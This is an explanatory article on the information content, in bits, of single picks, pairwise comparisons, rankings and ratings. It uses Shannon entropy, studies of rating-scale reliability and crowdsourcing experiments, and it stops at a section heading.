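# How much information rankings, ratings and pairwise comparisons carry compared with a single pick

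## What a bit measures in a pick, a comparison, a ranking and a rating

People asked to judge things usually answer in one of a few standard forms. A voter picks one name on a ballot, a viewer rates a film four stars out of five, a wine judge ranks the bottles, and an optician's patient compares two lenses and says which is sharper. Companies that train language models collect the same kinds of answer by asking people which of a model's outputs are better, then use the judgments to train the model further. These forms take different amounts of effort and reveal different amounts about the person who answers. The bit, a unit from information theory, can be used to compare how much each form reveals.

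Each form of answer has a maximum number of bits it can carry. Actual answers carry fewer because people contradict themselves, their answers are partly predictable, and whoever uses the answers may discard some of the information in them.

A small example is enough to derive the ceilings. An editor has four AI-written summaries of a long article, A, B, C and D. She can name the best one (a single pick), say which of two is better (a pairwise comparison), put all four in order without ties (a full ranking), or grade each from 1 to 5 (a rating). A learner then uses her answer to try to work out what she values in a summary. The arithmetic is the same whether the learner is a colleague or a computer program.

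### Counting the possible answers

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, treated a message as one item selected from a set of possible messages and considered its meaning irrelevant to the engineering problem. If all the messages are equally likely, the natural measure of information is the logarithm of their number. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, a word Shannon credited to J. W. Tukey. Learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true provides one bit. Because the measure is logarithmic, the bits stored by separate relays add up. One relay has two positions and stores one bit, two relays have four joint positions and store two bits, and ten relays have 1,024 joint positions and store ten bits.

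The number of possible answers limits how much information the editor's answer can carry. She can rank four summaries in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways and grade them in 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 ways.

| Form of answer | Possible answers | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two summaries | 2 | log₂(2) = 1 |
| Pick of the best of four | 4 | log₂(4) = 2 |
| Full ranking of four | 24 | log₂(24) = 4.58 |
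| Four ratings on a five-point scale | 625 | 4 × log₂(5) = 9.29 |

A pairwise comparison carries the least information, at most one bit, and researchers who build systems on human judgments often complain about this limit. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, say it is why a system may have to ask people thousands of questions before it learns what they like.

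The gaps between the forms depend on the number of options. With k options, a pick can carry at most log₂(k) bits and a full ranking at most log₂(k!), where k! is the product of all whole numbers up to k. For nine summaries, these limits are 3.17 and 18.47 bits, so the ranking can carry nearly six times as much as the pick, up from about twice as much. The limit for ratings grows more slowly than the limit for rankings, by 2.32 bits for each additional summary. From twelve summaries on, a full ranking can carry more than ratings, because there are more possible orders than ways to assign five grades.

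All these figures assume that every possible answer is equally likely. Suppose instead that the same four AI models write the summaries every day, and that the editor picks model A's half of the time, model B's a quarter of the time, and C's and D's an eighth of the time each. Her pick is now easier to guess, and learning it yields less. Shannon's measure for this is the entropy of the answer, the average number of bits gained by learning it:

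H = −Σ p log₂(p)

The sum runs over the possible answers, and p is the probability of each. An answer with probability ½ contributes one bit when it occurs, and one with probability ⅛ contributes three. For the editor's pick, that makes ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits, which is 0.25 bits below the maximum of 2. Shannon worked through the same probabilities for a source that emits four letters, and gave a code that writes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. With this code, a long record of picks takes an average of 1.75 binary digits per pick, and no code can average fewer. Entropy reaches its maximum, log₂ of the number of answers, only when all the answers are equally likely.

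Ratings lose more in this way than the other forms. Someone who mostly hands out fours and fives is using a five-point scale as if it had little more than two points. One person's grades also rise and fall together. If the editor is in a generous mood, or the article was easy to summarise, all four grades go up, so the fourth is partly predictable from the first three. Shannon proved that the joint entropy of several quantities is at most the sum of their separate entropies, with equality only if they are independent. The four grades therefore carry the full 9.29 bits only if the editor uses all five points on the scale equally often and her grade for one summary doesn't help predict her grades for the others.

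### A ranking as a series of picks

Shannon derived the entropy formula from three requirements, and one of them bears directly on rankings: if a person breaks a choice into successive choices, the entropies of the steps, weighted by how often each step occurs, must add up to the entropy of the whole. The editor can produce her ranking by picking the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. The steps have ceilings of 2, 1.58 and 1 bits, and the total is 4.58. A full ranking is therefore a pick, worth 2 bits, plus the order of the other three summaries, worth 2.58. (The Plackett–Luce model, a standard statistical model of rankings, likewise treats a ranking as a series of picks from a shrinking set.)

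Ratings can carry the most information of the four forms, but they do not always include a full ranking. Of the 625 ways to grade four summaries on a five-point scale, only 120 avoid a tie. Each of those 120 specifies one of the 24 possible orders and which of the five grades the editor left unused. The other 505 contain at least one tie and leave part of the order open. For example, an editor who grades the summaries 5, 5, 4 and 2 gives the learner information about levels, which no ranking contains, but does not show which of the top two she prefers.

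The 24 possible orders also determine the minimum number of comparisons needed to guarantee a full ranking. Each comparison splits the remaining orders into two groups, and at least one of the two answers leaves half of them or more. Four comparisons can distinguish at most 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 orders, which is too few, while five can distinguish up to 32. In general, guaranteeing a full ranking of k options takes at least log₂(k!) yes/no comparisons, rounded up, which is 5 for four options and 19 for nine.

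Five comparisons are enough to rank four summaries. The learner asks the editor to compare A with B, then C with D, then the two winners. Suppose A beats B, C beats D and A beats C. Each answer halves the number of possible orders, from 24 to 12 to 6 to 3, and so carries one bit. B could still be above C, between C and D, or below D. The fourth question compares B with C, and its answer carries only 0.92 bit because C wins in two of the three remaining orders. If C wins, a fifth question, B against D, settles the ranking and provides one more bit. This question is needed two times in three, so it adds 0.67 bit on average. Without rounding the individual terms, the total is 4.58 bits, exactly the entropy of the ranking.

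The first three of those questions were enough to find the best summary, and three is also the minimum, because every summary except the winner has to lose at least once. The identity of the best of four carries only 2 bits. The third bit is about the order of the others, since the learner has also found out that C beats D.

The bound counts only information and ignores how the questions can be arranged, so it is about one comparison too low for some longer lists. Stober and Weiß (2022) report in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* that the best known sorting method meets the bound exactly for every list of up to 11 items. The bound first fails at 12 items, where 29 comparisons would carry enough bits but a computer search in the 1960s showed that sorting takes 30. For 16 items, Stober and Weiß proved that the minimum is 46, one above the bound, which refuted a conjecture by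 the computer scientist Donald Knuth. For lists of the length that people rank by hand, log₂(k!) gives the number of comparisons needed exactly or very nearly.

### Why real answers carry less

Entropy measures how hard an answer is to predict. An answer can be hard to predict because the learner does not yet know the editor's preferences, or because the editor was not paying attention. If she answers by tossing a coin, each comparison has the full entropy of one bit, but the learner learns nothing about her preferences.

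Shannon met the same difficulty with noisy telegraph lines. He measured the information a line carries by subtracting the uncertainty that remains about the message after the signal is received. If a line transmits 1,000 binary symbols per second and gets 1 in 100 wrong, that uncertainty is 81 bits per second, so the line carries 919. Subtracting only the ten expected errors would give 990, which is too high because the recipient does not know where the errors are. The same subtraction would give 500 bits per second for a line so noisy that every received symbol is random, since half the symbols would be right by chance. That line carries no information, because the remaining uncertainty is the full 1,000 bits per second.

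What survives the deduction is the mutual information, the bits that one quantity gives about another. For the editor's answer and her preferences one can write it as

information gained = H(answer) − H(answer | preferences)

The first term is the entropy of the answer as the learner predicts it. The second is the average entropy that would remain if the learner knew her preferences perfectly, which reflects her own inconsistency. Mutual information is symmetric, so the result also equals the average drop in the learner's uncertainty about her preferences. That drop is the quantity of interest, but it is usually much harder to calculate directly.

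*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula to choose a robot's questions. The robot shows a person K possible movements and the person picks the best. An earlier method looked for the question that would rule out the most hypotheses about the person's taste. If the robot has no idea which speed between 0 and 10 metres per second the person likes, that method proposes a choice between 4.9 and 5.1, which splits the range in half but which no human can answer reliably. Bıyık and colleagues proved that the method even gives its top score to a question with K identical options. Mutual information gives such questions a score near zero, because it subtracts the person's uncertainty about the answer from the learner's, and both are high when the options are nearly identical. It is highest when the learner cannot guess the answer but the person finds it obvious.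 In simulations the robot learned faster when it chose questions this way, and people who used it found the questions easier.

For a single comparison the formula becomes very simple. Assume that the learner considers both answers equally likely beforehand, and that the editor's answer matches her real preference with probability p, whichever of the two summaries she prefers. The first term is then 1 bit. The second is the entropy of a two-way event with probability p, which information theorists write as h(p):

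information gained = 1 − h(p), where h(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Chance that the answer is right | Bits per comparison | Answers needed, at least, for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 34 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

The information falls steeply as accuracy drops. An editor who is right nine times in ten loses nearly half of the bit. When her accuracy is close to 50%, the information shrinks with the square of her edge over chance, so going from 60% to 55% accuracy halves the edge and cuts the information to about a quarter.

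Predictability and noise can also combine to reduce the information in a comparison. Suppose the learner is already 90% sure the editor prefers A to B, and her answers are right 90% of the time. The learner then expects her to say "A" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Her answer has an entropy of 0.68 bit. Of that, 0.47 bit comes from her inconsistency, leaving 0.21 bit of information about her preference.

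Noise also reduces the information in a pick. If the editor picks her true favourite among four summaries 70% of the time, and her mistakes are spread evenly over the other three, a pick carries 0.64 bits out of a possible 2. For ratings, the loss depends on the rater's reliability, which is the share of the variation in the grades that reflects real differences.

Applying the formula 1 − h(p) to an average accuracy underestimates the information in comparisons if accuracy varies between pairs and the learner can tell which pairs are judged more reliably. Suppose two editors are each right in 75% of comparisons. The first has a 75% chance of being right on every pair, and gives 0.19 bit per comparison. The second is always right on the half of the pairs where the summaries clearly differ, and guesses at random on the rest, where they hardly differ. If the learner can tell the two kinds of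 pair apart, the second editor gives an average of half a bit per comparison, well over twice as much.

### What processing can and cannot do to an answer

People's answers are usually converted before their final use, for example by turning grades into an order or keeping only the top choice. The data processing inequality limits all such conversions. If a program computes a ranking from the editor's ratings and nothing else, the ranking carries at most as much information about her preferences as the ratings did. Xie stated the consequence in lecture notes for a course at Duke University: "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference".

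For decades, figure skating converted ratings into rankings. *Rankings Versus Ratings*, a 2015 blog post on the mathematics of both, describes the old "6.0" system, in which each judge awarded points for technical merit and presentation, and the scorers then treated the points as a ranking. Points always determine an order, perhaps with ties, but converting them to a ranking discards the size of each lead, and no later calculation can recover it.

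The inequality also gives a lower bound on the mutual information between preferences and ratings, which cannot be measured directly because nobody can observe a person's preferences. In *How Many Bits Per Rating*, Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) had each person rate the same item twice. If the two ratings are related only through the preference behind them, the information they share cannot exceed the information that one rating carries about the preference. This assumes that the noise in the two ratings is independent and that the person did not change their mind in between. The first assumption is less likely to hold, because people may remember their earlier rating and repeat it, which makes their ratings look more informative than they are.

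Processing data can be useful in practice, even though the inequality means that it cannot add information. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) studies a program that sorts data points into two classes and must learn from examples where the centre of each class lies. It proves that for any finite number of examples, evenly divided between the classes, one can improve the program's accuracy by first projecting the data onto fewer dimensions, provided that the projection keeps the distance between the class centres. The projection helps by removing directions in which the data contain only noise, on which a program with few examples would otherwise waste some of them. An ideal classifier that already knows the distribution of the data gains nothing from this. For the same reason that the program benefits, a learner with a limited number of the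 editor's judgments might gain from a cleaned-up version of them.

The inequality also doesn't show which form of answer carries the most information when a person answers afresh in each. A pick that a program extracts from the editor's ranking cannot carry more information than the ranking, but a pick she makes in reply to a separate question can, if she thinks harder about one decision than about four. *Rankings Versus Ratings* reports from a 2015 conference on decision theory that people give preferences much more readily than ratings, and that the ratings they do give are often unreliable. If the editor fills in the grades at random, they carry no information about her preferences, even though the ceiling is 9.29 bits.

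### Choosing a summary and learning about the editor

So far, we have used bits to measure how much an answer reveals about the person who gave it. Bits can also measure how narrowly an answer selects an outcome, and the two measurements can easily differ.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure of the second kind. It divides the number of possible outcomes by the number that the chooser considers at least as good as the actual outcome, then takes log₂ of the result. If the newspaper prints the editor's favourite of four summaries, only one of the four is that good, so the selection is worth 2 bits. Printing her second choice is worth 1 bit, since two of the four are at least as good, and printing her last choice is worth 0 bits.

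On this measure, a full ranking achieves no more than a pick when the newspaper prints only one summary, because both select the same summary from the same four, which is worth 2 bits. The ranking's other 2.58 bits give the order of the three unprinted summaries. These bits are useful to a learner, but they help the newspaper only if it needs a second summary for another page or has to replace the first because of a mistake.

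The number of bits a judgment carries doesn't depend on how much its outcome matters. If a colleague who has worked with the editor for years is certain she will pick A, the colleague learns nothing from her pick, though the newspaper still gets the best of the four summaries. A learner who knew nothing about her taste could gain as much as 4.58 bits from her ranking of four summaries of an old article, even if the newspaper will never print any of them. A company that trains a language model on her judgments likewise has little use for the four summaries themselves. It wants to predict what she would think of summaries that no model has written yet.

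How much the lower places help with that depends on what the learner already assumes. Suppose A is short and accurate, B is short with a small error, C is long and accurate, and D is long with a small error. If the editor picks A, the learner finds out that she likes brevity, accuracy, or both. If she ranks them A, B, C, D, the learner can see that brevity outweighs a small error for her, and A, C, B, D would have shown the opposite. But a learner who assumed from the start that she values both qualities already knew that A would come first and D last. For that learner, the pick carried 0 bits, and the ranking carried at most 1 bit of a possible 4.58, from the order of B and C. Comparing only B and C would have supplied the same bit with less work.

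Programs that choose their own questions look for comparisons of this kind. Zhou and Biyik apply the mutual information formula to neural networks that predict human preferences. At each step, their program samples many networks consistent with the answers so far, then asks the person to compare the pair expected to give the most information about which network is right. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same criterion for a robot that compares pairs of movements, and focuses the questions on the features of the task for which the robot still needs the person's preferences. A comparison still carries at most one bit under either method, but a well-chosen question brings the answer closer to that limit and spares the person questions whose answers the program could have predicted.

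## Ratings of tones, foods and films

A grade can carry at most 2.32 bits on a five-point scale and 3.32 bits on a ten-point scale. How close real grades come to these limits depends on how many levels people can tell apart and how consistently they use them. Psychologists began measuring this in bits in the early 1950s. Much of the early work used simple sensations, such as the pitch of a tone, because the experimenter knows the right answer.

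### Tones

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) collected the early results. In one experiment, Irwin Pollack played listeners one tone at a time and asked them to identify it by number. The tones ranged from 100 to 8,000 cycles per second in equal logarithmic steps, and listeners were told the correct number after each answer. They made no mistakes when the set contained only two or three different tones. Mistakes were rare with four tones, frequent with five or more, and very common with fourteen.

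Miller treated the listener as a noisy communication channel, like those Shannon had studied. The tone is the input, the number the listener assigns to it is the output, and the mutual information between them is the amount of information the listener transmits. Fourteen equally likely tones carry 3.8 bits. Pollack's listeners transmitted about 2.5 of those, leaving 1.3 bits of uncertainty about the tone, roughly as much as in a choice between two or three equally likely tones. With only a few tones, the transmitted information rose in step with the input, up to about 2 bits. It then levelled off near 2.5 bits, enough to identify about six tones without error, since 2^2.5 is 5.7.

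Experiments on other sensations gave similar limits. W. R. Garner used up to 20 sound intensities and found a limit of 2.3 bits for loudness.

| What people judged | Limit in bits | Levels identified without error |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of a line, in the hardest version | 1.6 | 3 |
| Saltiness of a solution | 1.9 | 4 |
| Loudness | 2.3 | 5 |
| Pitch | 2.5 | 6 |
| Hue | 3.1 | 9 |
| Position of a pointer between two marks | 3.25 | 10 |

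Miller's estimates averaged 2.6 bits across attributes, or about 6.5 levels, with a standard deviation of 0.6 bits. Psychologists had long used seven-point rating scales on the intuition that finer scales add little. Miller thought Pollack's results suggested this intuition was fairly sound, at least for pitch.

The limit does not seem to come from the ear, since listeners who could tell five high tones apart in one series and five low tones apart in another could not tell all ten apart in a single series. The range of allowed answers does not seem to cause it either. When Hake and Garner asked observers to judge the position of a pointer, some could answer with any number from 0 to 100 and others only with the positions that occurred. Both groups transmitted about 3.25 bits, less than half of the 6.66 bits that 101 possible answers could carry. People with absolute pitch are an exception,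 since they can name 50 or 60 pitches, which takes more than 5.6 bits. Miller said he could not explain how they do it.

The things people rate in everyday life, such as meals or summaries, differ in many ways at once. People transmit more information when they judge several attributes than when they judge one, but less than the sum of what they transmit about each alone. They transmitted 2.5 bits when judging only pitch and 2.3 when judging only loudness, but when they judged both they transmitted 3.1 bits, less than the sum of 4.8. Pollack and Ficks varied six attributes of a sound, including its pitch, loudness, duration and location, with five levels of each. That made 5⁶ = 15,625 different sounds, or 13.9 bits of input. Listeners transmitted 7.2 bits, enough to identify about 150 sounds. This was far more than anyone had managed with a single attribute, but only 1.2 bits per attribute,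 about half the figure for pitch alone.

In a later test, Pollack and Ficks used eight attributes with two levels each. The total was nearly the same, 6.9 bits out of a possible 8, so many crude judgments together carried about as much information as fewer, finer ones.

The listeners who reached 7.2 bits rated each of the six attributes separately. An editor's single overall grade for a summary, from 1 to 5, carries less information than that, however many qualities she weighed. A learner who wants more has to ask for separate grades, such as one for accuracy and one for length.

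### Foods, and the step from reliability to bits

In 1954 the psychologist A. W. Bendig had 236 people rate 20 foods on scales of two to nine categories. Food preferences have no correct answers, so Bendig could check the ratings only by comparing them with other ratings, whereas Pollack could mark ratings of his tones right or wrong.

Psychologists measure the reliability of ratings in two ways. Test–retest reliability is the correlation between the ratings that the same people give on two occasions, while inter-rater reliability measures how well different people agree. The two can differ widely for foods. If half the raters love liver, the other half hate it, and all of them give the same ratings each time, test–retest reliability is high and inter-rater reliability is low. Test–retest reliability is the relevant measure for learning one person's preferences, because inter-rater reliability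 counts real differences in taste as noise.

Reliability converts into bits under the assumption that ratings follow a bell curve. Let a rating X be the sum of the person's real preference T and an independent error E, both normally distributed. The reliability r is var(T)/var(X), so the error accounts for a share 1 − r of the variance. A normal quantity with variance v has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πe·v). The information gained is H(answer) − H(answer | preferences), and once the preference is fixed, only the error still varies:

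information gained = ½ log₂(2πe·var(X)) − ½ log₂(2πe·var(E)) = ½ log₂(var(X)/var(E)) = −½ log₂(1 − r)

A rating with a reliability of 0.5 carries 0.5 bits, one with 0.75 carries 1 bit, and one with 0.9 carries 1.66 bits. Each time the share of noise halves, the rating gains half a bit, so raising reliability from 0.90 to 0.95 adds as much information as raising it from 0 to 0.5.

The formula assumes a continuous rating, so it overstates the information that coarse scales carry. A two-point answer can carry at most 1 bit, but the formula gives more than that whenever the reliability is above 0.75. It also exceeds the maximum for a five-point scale when the reliability is above 0.96, and for a ten-point scale when it is above 0.99.

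Coarse scales also lose information at lower reliabilities. Suppose a diner's impression of a dish has a reliability of 0.5, but she can only report whether the dish was above or below average. The more she truly likes a dish, the more likely she is to say "above". Across all dishes, this probability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so her inconsistency accounts for an average of 0.72 bits of the answer's 1 bit of entropy. The remaining 0.28 bits are information about how much she likes the dish, a little over half of what her full impression carries.

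### How many points a scale needs

According to the review in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (Preston and Colman, 2000), Bendig's studies of 1953 and 1954 found roughly the same test–retest reliability for scales with two, three, five, seven and nine categories, and lower reliability for 11-point scales. This suggested that the number of categories hardly matters up to nine, but Garner argued in 1960 that a scale needs more than 20 to collect the most information. In 1970 Green and Rao put the figure at six or seven.

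Some of this disagreement arises because Bendig measured reliability and Garner measured information. A longer scale can carry more information at the same reliability. By the formula, a fine-grained rating with a reliability of 0.8 carries 1.16 bits, while a two-point answer with the same reliability must carry less than one bit. Viswanathan and Sudman (1992), in *Maximum Versus Meaningful Discrimination in Scale Responses*, note that studies of transmitted information generally found that it rises with the number of categories, though in some studies it levels off.

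Preston and Colman's own experiment did find differences in reliability. They asked 149 people, most of them students at the University of Leicester, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person answered the same five questions about the service on scales that had from 2 to 11 points, and on one that ran from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the whole questionnaire again.

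| Points on the scale | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The share of noise falls by half between two points and nine, from 12% to 6%. The decline in reliability on the longest scales is less certain. The nine-point scale was significantly more reliable than the 101-point scale, but the drop from 10 points to 11 could be chance. Respondents gave the two-point scale 18 out of 100 for letting them express their feelings adequately and the 101-point scale 79, although they found the 101-point scale the slowest to use.

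Computer simulations usually show no penalty for long scales. Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer (1985), in *The effect of number of rating scale categories*, found that reliability rose steadily up to seven points and then barely changed, even with 100. Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, offer an explanation for the mismatch between simulations and people. Their simulated respondents have a true opinion, add normally distributed noise to it, and report the category the result falls in. When the noise was the same for every scale, the gains levelled off somewhere between 5 and 10 categories, and further categories did no harm. When noise grew with the number of categories, because people struggle to tell neighbouring points apart, the best length was seven, five or four points, depending on how fast the noise grew.

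In the steepest of these simulations, the noise rose from a fifth of the spread of true opinions on a two-point scale to twice the spread on a 20-point scale. The noise on the 20-point scale means a reliability of 0.2, and by the formula such a rating carries at most 0.16 bits, even with 20 categories.

Whether real people become noisier on longer scales seems to depend on the task. Hake and Garner's observers lost no information by answering from 0 to 100. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment that is evidence against their own warning. In it, Haslbeck and colleagues had people report their moods six times a day for two weeks, some on a seven-point scale and others from 0 to 100. The 0–100 reports correlated better with separate measures of mental health.

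Extra scale points may not reflect distinctions that matter to people. Viswanathan and Sudman give the example of shoppers who think of breakfast cereals as simply high or low in calories. Given a five-point scale, these shoppers may use all five points consistently, even though the difference between a four and a five doesn't affect what they buy. In their studies, people used fewer scale points for qualities that they sorted into fewer groups when free to choose the number of groups. Viswanathan and Sudman also report the objection that Miller's paper is weak support for seven-point scales, because naming tones tests perception and provides little evidence about judgments that people make from memory.

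Most of the evidence indicates that scales with two to four points lose information. A 1980 review by Eli Cox, excerpted in RMT's *Notes and Quotes*, concluded that two or three categories transmit too little information and that more than nine add almost none. The exact number to use remains unsettled, and *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) describes the findings on whether more points are better as inconclusive.

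### The same film rated twice

The reliability formula depends on the bell curve, but the lower bound that Kluver and colleagues took from repeated ratings does not. To see why the bound holds, call a viewer's two ratings of the same film R₁ and R₂ and the preference behind them T. The information that R₁ gives about T and R₂ together can be split up in two ways:

I(R₁; T, R₂) = I(R₁; T) + I(R₁; R₂ | T)

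I(R₁; T, R₂) = I(R₁; R₂) + I(R₁; T | R₂)

The last term of the first line is whatever the two ratings share beyond the preference. If the noise in one rating is independent of the noise in the other, they share nothing beyond it, and this term is zero. The total is then simply I(R₁; T), the number of bits that one rating carries about the preference. The last term of the second line cannot be negative, because mutual information never is. The total is therefore at least I(R₁; R₂), which anyone with the pairs of ratings can calculate:

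I(R₁; R₂) ≤ I(R₁; T)

Suppose a viewer likes half of all films, and her thumbs up or down matches her real preference 90% of the time. Each answer then carries 0.53 bits about her preference. If she rates a film twice, her answers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time. The two answers therefore share 1 − h(0.82) = 0.32 bits. This lower bound underestimates the 0.53 bits in a single answer because both ratings contain noise.

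The bound assumes that the noise in the two ratings is independent and that the viewer's preference doesn't change between them. The first assumption matters more. If her preference changes, the ratings agree less and the estimate falls, but it is still a lower bound as long as the change is unrelated to the noise in her first rating. If she instead repeats a rating she remembers, she repeats its noise too, and the estimate can rise above the true figure.

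A habit of grading generously could do the same, since it raises both ratings whatever the film. Some evidence suggests that this effect is small. *Information based clustering*, a paper on grouping similar items, used six-point ratings from EachMovie, a film site with more than 70,000 raters, to calculate how much information the same viewer's ratings of two different films share. Generous grading should add to this shared information too, but the average was 0.052 bits per pair, although the most closely related pair shared 0.89 bits.

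Kluver and colleagues recommended an experiment in which different groups of users rate films on different scales and then rate them again later. Nobody had run it when they presented their work in 2012. They instead used data that Cosley and colleagues had collected for a 2003 study of how the design of recommendation sites affects people's opinions. They took the time per rating from a 2011 study by Sparling and Sen.

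| Scale | Ceiling in bits | Bits per rating, at least | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 | 0.423 | 0.108 |
| 6 points | 2.58 | 0.825 | not given |
| 10 points | 3.32 | 0.813 | 0.188 |

Going from two points to six nearly doubled the information, and going from six to ten added nothing. Pollack's listeners levelled off at close to the same number of choices, though the film ratings carried much less than 2.5 bits. Some of that gap arises because the bound counts the noise twice. Film viewers also get no feedback, whereas Pollack's listeners learned the right answer after every tone. In simulations of scales with up to about 70 points, Kluver and colleagues found that the information rose with the number of choices until it reached a limit, which was lower for noisier raters.

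Bits per second are the bits per rating multiplied by the ratings per second. The figures imply that a two-point rating takes about 3.9 seconds and a ten-point rating about 4.3. The ten-point rating takes roughly a tenth longer but yields almost twice as much information, so it provides 74% more bits per second. Raters presumably spend most of the time recalling the film and deciding what they thought of it, and a two-point scale does not shorten that.

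The site's users benefit from this information only if the recommendations reflect it. Kluver and colleagues also examined Jester, a collection of joke ratings, and measured how many bits a program's predictions carried about people's actual ratings. Predictions carried the most when the program learned from ratings on a ten-point scale, and less when it learned from coarse scales such as thumbs up or down.

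A per-second figure doesn't account for people who never answer. In a Netflix test, a thumbs prompt drew about three times as many ratings as a five-star prompt. Hu, Ahn and Jasin (2026), in *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes*, calculated how far participation can fall before a finer scale yields less information than a coarser one. They considered a company that asks customers to rate items and then selects the best few. They measured each answer by its Fisher information, which describes how precisely the answer lets the company estimate an item's unknown quality, on a scale where observing a customer's exact opinion would be worth 1. Using film ratings from MovieLens, they put a five-point answer at 0.78 and a like/dislike answer at 0.45, a ratio of 1.73.

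The like/dislike answer did poorly partly because Hu and colleagues counted four or five stars as a like. Most viewers liked the films that were in close competition for selection, so another like did little to separate them. With a ratio of 1.73, the five-point scale is better if it cuts the number of completed questionnaires by less than about 40%. If it cuts them by two thirds, as the Netflix test suggests, the company learns more from like/dislike answers.

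A site can also try to reduce the noise in ratings instead of changing the scale. In *Rating support interfaces to improve user experience and recommender accuracy*, Nguyen, Kluver and colleagues showed people examples of their earlier ratings while they rated something new, and found that this made their ratings more consistent. However, people who see the same examples on both occasions may also repeat the same mistakes, so some of the consistency may come from those mistakes rather than from their preferences.

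### When a rating carries more than a comparison

Under the reliability formula, a rating carries more information than a noiseless comparison if the rating's reliability exceeds 0.75. Real comparisons are noisy too, so the threshold is lower. A comparison that is right nine times in ten carries 0.53 bits, about the same as a rating with a reliability of 0.52.

Film ratings on a six-point scale may well exceed the higher threshold. If ratings are normally distributed, two ratings with correlation r share −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits. Shared information of 0.825 bits then corresponds to a reliability of 0.83, at which a single rating carries about 1.26 bits. This estimate is rough because six-point ratings are not continuous and any memory of the earlier rating inflates the figure.

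But a rating covers one item, while a comparison covers two. If the editor grades summaries A and B separately, the learner can work out which she prefers, though some of the bits in the grades carry other information, such as how good both summaries are and how far apart they are. For normally distributed grades with independent errors, the chance that the better summary gets the higher grade is ½ + arcsin(√r)/π.

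| Reliability | Bits in one rating | Bits shared by two ratings of one item | Chance that ratings put two items in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 75% |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 83% |
| 0.9 | 1.66 | 1.20 | 90% |

At a reliability of 0.75, the editor's two grades carry two bits in total, twice as much as a noiseless comparison, but they put the summaries in the wrong order one time in six. The comparison is therefore more useful to a learner who only needs to know which summary is better. It doesn't show whether either summary is good enough to print, since both could be terrible.

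The difference is larger with longer lists. Ranking Bendig's 20 foods takes log₂(20!) = 61 bits. Twenty ratings with a reliability of 0.75 carry only 20 bits, so they must leave most of the order undetermined, although they suggest a winner for each of the 190 pairs. Noise-free comparisons could determine the full order, but it would take at least 62 of them, about three times the number of ratings.

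Comparisons also cancel some of the noise in ratings, since a generous mood does not change whether the editor prefers A or B. If she grades A on a good day and B on a bad one, or if two editors with different standards grade one summary each, the gap between the grades partly reflects the difference in mood or standards. The reliability of separate ratings therefore does not determine how accurately the same people would compare items. Measuring that requires experiments that collect both scores and comparisons for the same items.

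## Comparing against scoring in seven crowdsourcing tasks

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues ran seven experiments of this kind on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Each experiment had 100 participants, who earned 20 cents each. They randomly assigned each participant either to give a number for every item or to choose the item with the larger number from each pair.

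Five of the tasks had right answers. Participants judged what share of a box a circle filled, how old people in photographs were, how far apart American cities were, how high a piano note was, and how many words in a paragraph were misspelled. In the other two tasks, they gave opinions on how relevant an image was to the search query "Internet" and how good a product's tagline was.

Shah and colleagues then turned the scores into comparisons to count errors the same way for both groups. If a participant guessed 34 for one photograph and 41 for the next, that counted as saying the second person was older. A tie counted as half an error. The table gives the results, with error rates converted to bits using 1 − h(p). The times are medians for the whole task.

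| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Bits when comparing | Bits when scoring | Time to compare | Time to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% | 18% | 0.67 | 0.32 | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 0.44 | 0.34 | 31 s | 70 s |
| City distances | 17% | 46% | 0.34 | 0.005 | 84 s | 305 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 31% | 0.28 | 0.11 | 66 s | 134 s |
| Misspelled words | 40% | 46% | 0.03 | 0.005 | 144 s | 525 s |
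| Search results | 22% disagreement | 27% disagreement | – | – | 105 s | 185 s |
| Taglines | 29% disagreement | 31% disagreement | – | – | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring in all seven tasks. For circle areas, it doubled the information about which of two circles was larger. For misspelled words, the difference in error rate was only half as big, but comparing gave about six times as much information, because bits fall steeply as the error rate nears 50%.

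The city distances are the least certain figures. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, a 2015 sequel by Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, gives scored distances an error of 20% instead of 46%, and a time of 144 seconds instead of 305. At 20%, the scores carry 0.28 bits about the order, not far below the 0.34 bits from comparing. The sequel also changes several other entries. Scored misspellings now have an error of 42%, and scoring does slightly better than comparing on taglines, with 42% disagreement against 44%. The 2014 table may have put the 144 seconds in the wrong cell, since it gives that as the time for comparing misspellings, which the sequel puts at 316. The 2016 journal version by Shah and colleagues keeps the revised figures, which still show that comparing produces fewer errors in six of the seven tasks and takes less time in all seven.

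### What the error rates leave out

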